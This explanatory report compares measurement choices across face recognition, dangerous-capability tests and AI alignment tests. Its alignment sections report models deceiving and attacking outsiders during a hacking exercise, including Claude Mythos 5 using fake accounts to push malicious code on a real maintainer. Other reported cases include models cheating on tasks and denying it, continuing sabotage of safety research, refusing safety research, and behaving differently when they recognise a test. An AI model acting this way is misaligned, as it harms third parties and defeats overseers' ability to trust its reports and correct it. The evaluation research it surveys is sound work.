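Better software would make the threshold easier to choose. The laboratory tested a version that is several years old, and in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says newer versions are more accurate and less biased. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from Idemia, which, according to a second Home Office summary, is intended for a new national face matching service. The department says police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation", so whether they do will again depend on the threshold.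 In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, the government promised a law to govern police use and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

### The price of each error

A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, so there is no need to weigh one against the other to prefer it. With the algorithm fixed, raising the threshold makes sense only if the false alarms it prevents matter more than the matches it loses. The laboratory's figures show how heavily false alarms must be weighed against lost matches to justify each increase. The last column assumes equal numbers of searches for people inside and outside the gallery.

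| Change of threshold | Extra misses per 100 people in the gallery | False alarms avoided per 100 people outside it | Worthwhile if one false alarm is at least as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.02 misses |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.05 misses |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 misses |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 28 misses |

Choosing a threshold of 0.75 over 0.80 implies that one miss is worse than 20 false alarms, while insisting on 0.90 implies that one false alarm is worse than 27 misses. Most people would probably reject both judgments for these photographs, so some thresholds are easier to defend than others even though none is neutral. The base rate also matters. If only 15 of every 100 searches are for people in the gallery, the 28 in the last row falls to about 5.

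The right threshold also depends on the case. Police use the same database to identify burglars and to identify missing or dead people, so a single threshold is a compromise between the two uses.

People who agree on how serious an average error is could still disagree about who should bear it, because the two thresholds produce different inequalities. At 0.90, there are no false alarms, but the software finds 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. At 0.80, it finds about 99% of each group, but the false alarms fall almost entirely on Asian and Black people.

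Whether a threshold improves the results can depend on whether one measures each group's share of the errors or the number of innocent people who come under suspicion. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the wrong top candidate if the people in the searches resembled the people police arrest, about 10% of whom are Black. With no threshold, Black people would make up 14% of the wrong candidates. With a threshold of 0.70, their share would rise to 25%, but the software would return so many fewer candidates that the number of Black people wrongly named would fall from 14 to about 3 in every 100 searches.

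The FERET testers summarised each system at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. That works as a summary, but using the same threshold as a policy isn't neutral, because it treats a wrongly suspected person and a missed offender as equally serious. Keeping Amazon's default of 80% isn't neutral either, because Amazon chose it with other customers in mind.

A claim about accuracy can be complete without settling which threshold is right. The ACLU could have written that, at the default threshold of 80%, Rekognition wrongly matched 5% of 535 people to faces in a gallery of 25,000 that didn't include them. Amazon could have replied with the false alarm rate at 99% and the share of correct matches lost by raising the threshold from 80%. A sheriff who read both would have known how the errors differed between the two thresholds, and would have had to decide which errors to accept.

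## Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A face recognition vendor wants a high score on every test it enters, but an AI developer's preference depends on what the test is for. At a launch, a high score attracts customers. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with results it called state of the art, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But when a test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, so a low score is more convenient.

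A tester can raise or lower a score by allowing one attempt or ten, providing good tools or none, and spending an hour or a month on the instructions. If testers keep adjusting a setup until the result looks plausible, a team that expects and would welcome a low score will probably stop early, even if nobody intends to cheat. The precautions in NIST's tests, such as secret photographs, stop vendors from inflating a score but don't stop a tester from getting a low score by not trying hard enough.

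The way a test scores refusals can change a model's reported accuracy. In one part of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. This is reasonable for measuring what a member of the public could get from the model, but it understates what the model knows, which matters if someone finds a way around the safeguards. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

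### Questions, plans and laboratory work

Researchers have used question sets, planning exercises and a laboratory trial to test whether AI would help a novice with dangerous biology. Question sets are the cheapest. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones. They cite a 2025 finding by the test's developers that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

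The experts' scores are low partly because of this marking rule. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives the experts' accuracy as 21.1% on the questions that don't need images. Someone who judged each statement correctly 73% of the time would score about the same on questions with five statements, because 0.73 to the fifth power is about 0.21. If each statement earned its own mark, that person would score 73%.

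Beam's developer left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, and it warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. Listing Beam's score beside that of a model that answered all 279 would mean comparing results from different sets of questions under the same test name.

Question sets also don't involve novices, since experts write the questions in technical language and the model answers them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers.

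An uplift trial compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Anthropic ran such trials on acquiring biological weapons before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to place the model under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. Most published studies of this kind have covered planning and finding information, so a participant can succeed without getting anything to work in practice.

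They also tend to be small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. Suppose four of five people with the model write an adequate plan, and one of five without it does. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Graded marks give more information than pass or fail, but with ten people it is hard to tell a modest benefit from none.

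Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study of written and computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long coding task each. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

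A ratio like that is hard to interpret without the starting point, because rises from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, whereas the study gave novices ample time, so their scores are not fully comparable. For a safety decision, the most worrying result may be that the models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. A more skilled user would probably have got more help from them.

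Hong and colleagues ran the comparison in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled stages in producing a virus. The internet was available to all of them, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

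| Design | Who is tested | Compared with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | a model alone | expert virologists | picking out every true statement | leading model of 2025 beat 94% of experts |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | novices with the model | novices with the internet only | progress on a plan | notable uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | novices with several models | novices without AI | correct answers and working code | 4.16 times as accurate |
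| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with several models | 76 novices with the internet only | completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

All four results can be true, because a written test measures knowledge, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Time also matters, because the people without AI had 156 hours in the laboratory and unlimited attempts, so they could eventually find much of what a model would have told them on the first day. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. AI users also made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials only about as often as the others, because the models often gave wrong details.

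The laboratory trial also looks different depending on which results people quote. On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

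A developer seeking reassurance could quote the first result, and a campaigner could quote the last. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, so they could not have chosen it after seeing the results. But the smaller steps are more informative about partial help, because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a computer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The same arithmetic gives the chance of a false alarm in a face gallery, with enrolled people in place of attempts. If a tester instead required all ten attempts to succeed, the model's chance of passing would be 1 in 10 billion.

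An attacker who can try again unnoticed, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success, so the 65% is the relevant figure. The 10% is more relevant if the first failure alerts the defenders, or if someone asks a model for ten plans and can't tell which one is sound. The second case is common in biology, where a beginner may need weeks to find out that a plan has failed.

As in face recognition, the independence assumption can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was around 50%. If attempts were independent, a model with that success rate would succeed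 at least once in ten attempts on 99.9% of tasks. But if the model can't do a third of the tasks at all, the true figure is about two-thirds.

METR normally runs a model six times on each task, which isn't enough to distinguish tasks the model can't do from tasks it rarely completes. A model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs 53% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore have been able to complete some of the tasks it seemed unable to do if it had been given 20 or 50 attempts. That makes little difference to a company choosing a coding assistant, but it matters if someone could run the model thousands of times to attack a bank.

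### The length of a task

METR is best known for its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. People often take it for the length of time a model can work unaided, but models usually finish much faster than the experts do. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

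p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t / h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's first time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Depending on the success rate, the same model could be described as managing nearly two working days of work or about one hour. The two figures imply that β is about 0.53, and extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about nine seconds, though nobody should take that literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

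An employer who has to check all the work may find even an 80% success rate too low. For a dangerous capability, the 50% threshold used to define a time horizon may be too strict, since an attacker who can make many attempts can use a model that usually fails.

The estimates are also very uncertain for the longest horizons. Two days after METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, gave the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the model could already do most of the tasks in it. A safety policy that took effect at 40 hours would have been impossible to apply to this result, because 40 hours falls inside the interval.

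METR has since added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports the view that the recent gains are real. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. The 2026 models are all well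 past the range where a small improvement could produce a large jump in the horizon.

But the horizons come from tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are relevant to another danger METR looks for, that AI could take over AI research, because research requires choosing which question to work on as well as writing code.

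### The same model in two setups

METR spends part of each evaluation finding a harness that gets good work out of the model. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, shows most clearly how much the harness can matter. It isn't a test of dangerous capabilities, but ARC Prize, which runs it, has published results for the same models with two different harnesses.

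The dispute began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to memory. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

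When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in both the standard setup and an adapted one, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in that setup. The table is based on the assumption that the 97.7% comes from an adapted setup, since it is far above the standard score.

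| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapted setup and trails by almost 9 points in the standard one. The setup can also distort the apparent rate of progress. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, so a reader would conclude that scores had risen 13-fold in two months. In the standard setup they rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the harness. The harness does explain that 37-point gap, but the eightfold rise in the standard setup came from the model.

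Both sides have good reasons for their preferred setup. OpenAI argues that people should test a model the way its customers use it. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for everyone, so that comparisons between companies don't depend on whose engineers built the better memory. It also thinks a truly general intelligence should manage without special help. It now publishes both scores with labels. The Decoder reports that one point still in dispute in July was whether the standard setup had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features.

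For a dangerous capability, the adapted setup is the safer guide, because anyone who means harm will use whatever works best. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and its scores in the standard setup went as low as 17.5%. An evaluator who stopped there would have badly underrated a model that could score 99.9%. Spending more wouldn't have revealed the error, because the run that scored 17.5% cost about $38,000 and the one that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. The developer usually knows best how to get the best performance from its own model, so outside testers may depend on help from a company that would prefer a low score.

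The human score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on what testers count. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. This figure is lower because the scoring rule compares the number of moves a player needed with a human baseline, so a player who solves a game in many more moves than the baseline gets a low score.

### Benchmarks and workplaces

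Good performance on benchmarks doesn't guarantee good work in an office. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

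None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so each had a success rate of 0%, although one earned an average of 82% of the marks. Like the Virology Capabilities Test, the stricter measure gives no credit for work that is nearly right. The 0% is more useful to an employer who would publish the work unchecked, but the 82% might be more informative if somebody were going to edit it. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. A benchmark with one correct answer per question seldom exposes these faults.

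A single index can hide such differences even when the models are compared only on benchmarks. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, though they judged it bad at software engineering. They chose 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. The two studies' rankings differ on which model is better at "real work", but they are compatible because the studies sampled different work.

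In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the gap between benchmarks and workplaces undermines forecasts based on time horizons. He compared horizons derived from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of measuring them. But METR agrees about the direction, having found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

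How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Hacking resembles a benchmark because an attacker quickly learns whether a break-in has worked and can let the model try again. Poor results on office work are therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless in hacking. The gap between test scores and practical results is likely to be wider in laboratory biology, where feedback is slow and much of the skill is manual, as Hong and colleagues found with 2025 models.

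### Showing a danger or ruling it out

A safety policy based on results like these can require stronger safeguards once a test shows that a danger is present, or require them until a test rules the danger out. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong. When it is weak, only the first allows release without those safeguards.

Suppose a policy treats a doubling of novices' success as dangerous. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI, so the models pass under the first rule. Whether they pass under the second depends on the range of benefits consistent with the data. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is spread roughly evenly around that estimate on a logarithmic scale, there is about one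 chance in eight that the true figure is 2 or more. The models therefore fail the second rule, which requires 95% confidence that there is no doubling, but they would pass if the threshold were a tripling.

The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks proved too hard. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time. They advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, more practiced users and extra tools built around the models could all change the benefit. The models in the trial are long out of date by December 2026, so the result can't show that any current model is safe.

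The rule also determines whether a developer gains from a weak test. If only proof of danger counts, a small trial makes release easier because it will seldom detect any. If the developer has to rule the danger out, a small trial leaves too wide a confidence interval to do so, and the developer can't release the model. The second rule still doesn't prevent poor elicitation. A tester who gives a model bad instructions in 10,000 runs will get a precise estimate of its capability that is much too low.

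METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this. It found the model a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this finding mainly on one task about training a small language model cheaply, along with a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. A judgment of "unlikely" would be enough for a policy that acts on evidence of danger, but a policy that requires the danger to be ruled out would also have to state how low the probability must be.

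Readers have limited means of checking such a judgement. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR then examined the company more closely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their work. That reason is plausible, particularly if one is worried about the speed of AI development. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers know that the published evidence is incomplete.

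Easy tests become less useful for ruling out danger as models improve. A low score on the Virology Capabilities Test would have been reassuring, but once a model beats nearly all the experts, the test can't show how much greater the danger is. Developers then need slower and more expensive trials with people. If they instead keep the same questions and raise the score that triggers concern, they are changing the decision threshold without any new evidence about harm.

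### Changing the criterion afterwards

Testers often have to change a criterion after work has begun, and doing so isn't always suspicious. The most important consideration is whether they knew which result the change would favour. British police chiefs, for example, loosened the threshold for searches of custody photographs after they saw how many leads they had lost with the stricter one.

Hong and colleagues changed their criteria more than once. On the second day, few people were passing the first exercise, so they added an easier standard that let participants move on. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task to a fifth of the original level, to allow for limits in the materials they had supplied. Nobody analysing the data yet knew which participants had used AI, so the new level couldn't have been chosen to favour either group. It could still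 have raised the absolute success rates. Some of the nine people who completed the core tasks might not have done so under the original criterion.

METR routinely makes some decisions after the results arrive. It looks for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, since these could make the scores too high, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding how to score them. It also checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish, since too small a budget could make the scores too low. In January 2026, METR changed its task set and recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which is good evidence that the change had not favoured particular models.

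ARC Prize added the adapted setup to its leaderboard after OpenAI had published its complaint about the standard one, so it knew which company had asked for the change and roughly how it would affect scores. It also kept the standard score, so anyone who suspects that the adapted setup inflates scores can still compare GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July.

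## Tests of AI alignment

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls finding out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do. As in face recognition, the result depends on the task, conditions and threshold. The conditions also create a problem that face recognition testers never had, because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested.

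### Asking a model and watching it

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

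The rate of unsanctioned action against real people or organisations depends on which runs one counts. AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found such action in 10, or 8%. Anthropic counts 9 of the 43 runs by Mythos 5, or 21%. If those nine are among AISI's ten, the other models took such action in one of their 79 runs.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI still wasn't sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model had only made a mistake, better information should have stopped it.

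Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run. On a long task, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it questions about the maintainer.

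With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A tester who only asked questions would have thought the model fairly well behaved, even though it failed every run. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The direct order had more effect than the evidence, but 3 runs is still too many for such a clear order.

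For other models, the finding depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the seven showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mentioning harm in the question may itself prompt a cautious answer.

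The timing of the question also affected the answers. The further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. About 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that allow a model to finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

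A model asked about itself may fail to admit something true or confess to something false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in another AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found the opposite error in Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to have a secret aim. When asked 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, the model made four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective.

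Questions are still useful for working out what went wrong. A model that doesn't recognise an attack as harmful probably needs different training from one that recognises the harm and attacks anyway.

### Which behaviour counts

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it didn't.

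| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
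| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack was not allowed, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't work out how to carry one out, so it might attack if attacking were easier. A test that counts only completed misconduct will make a less capable model look better aligned than it is.

The result also depends on which stage of an attack is counted. Seven of the eight models sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six sometimes tried to deliver one. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver an attack in only 8%. Part of that difference comes from the test, because Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs.

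Greater capability can cancel out the benefit of better alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, to be the best-aligned model it had released. It added that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that its skill at hacking and programming made it better at working around restrictions. If a model tries to break the rules half as often as an earlier model, but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, it does more damage.

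UK AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research show the same dependence on the task. No model started sabotage unprompted, but most models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way when they took over the work. A developer could truthfully report the first result and leave out the second. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes an earlier round that found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, although two of them frequently refused to help with safety research. Refusals don't count as sabotage, but a laboratory relying on those two models for the research would have got little help.

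### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked the models to sort them. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI worked through a task with tools.

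Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

These scores also depend on which question the researchers ask. On transcripts from two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0% to 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of useful work. Needham's team had picked five questions that worked well for one model and used them for all nine models. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately and found that using a fixed set could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between their best and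 worst models.

The score also depends partly on which real-use transcripts the researchers collected, much as early face recognition scores depended on whose photographs a laboratory had. In one of Li's experiments, all the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the effect was large enough to change the ranking.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Unprompted mentions are closer to a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning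 it.

Developers now report such figures in system cards, the documents they publish about each new model. Li and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI measured the opposite mistake in a September 2026 addendum to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its finding that in 0.76% of real internal use, or about one case in 130, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation. A model's remark that "this is only a simulation" is therefore weak evidence that it is in one, and AISI advises testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because of such a remark. During a test in July, Mythos 5 correctly identified that it was being tested but mistook the maintainer for part of the test.

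A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the measured rate of misconduct is too low. The rate can also be too high, because a model may behave worse if it believes that its target is simulated and nobody would be harmed. In 89% of AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning made-up results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

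The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training. The fall from 60% to zero is too large to ignore, but these data don't show how much each cause contributed. Testers could investigate this by weakening the internal signals associated with recognising a test and checking whether behaviour gets worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the interventions require access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

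A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be a worse problem than the gap between studio and street photographs, because another test of the same kind won't reveal how the model behaves otherwise. Testers can measure the gap between photographs by sending volunteers past a street camera, as the National Physical Laboratory did, and a face doesn't change because somebody is testing the software. The closest parallel in face recognition is the Berlin trial, in which volunteers may have looked at the cameras more than other passengers did, though the software had no way of responding to the test.

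### Detecting lies from inside a model

If a model's words and test behaviour can both mislead, its internal activity might be more reliable. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe, a detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. As Cooney and colleagues describe the method, the researchers gave a model factual statements with instructions to be honest, then with instructions to deceive, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two patterns of activity. The probe gives each response a score, averaged over its words. The threshold is the score that only 1% of responses to everyday requests exceed.

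Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments instead of whole responses. Setting the threshold as the paper described, with no other change, lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. Reaching a 1% false alarm rate required this stricter threshold, so the original one must have allowed more false alarms.

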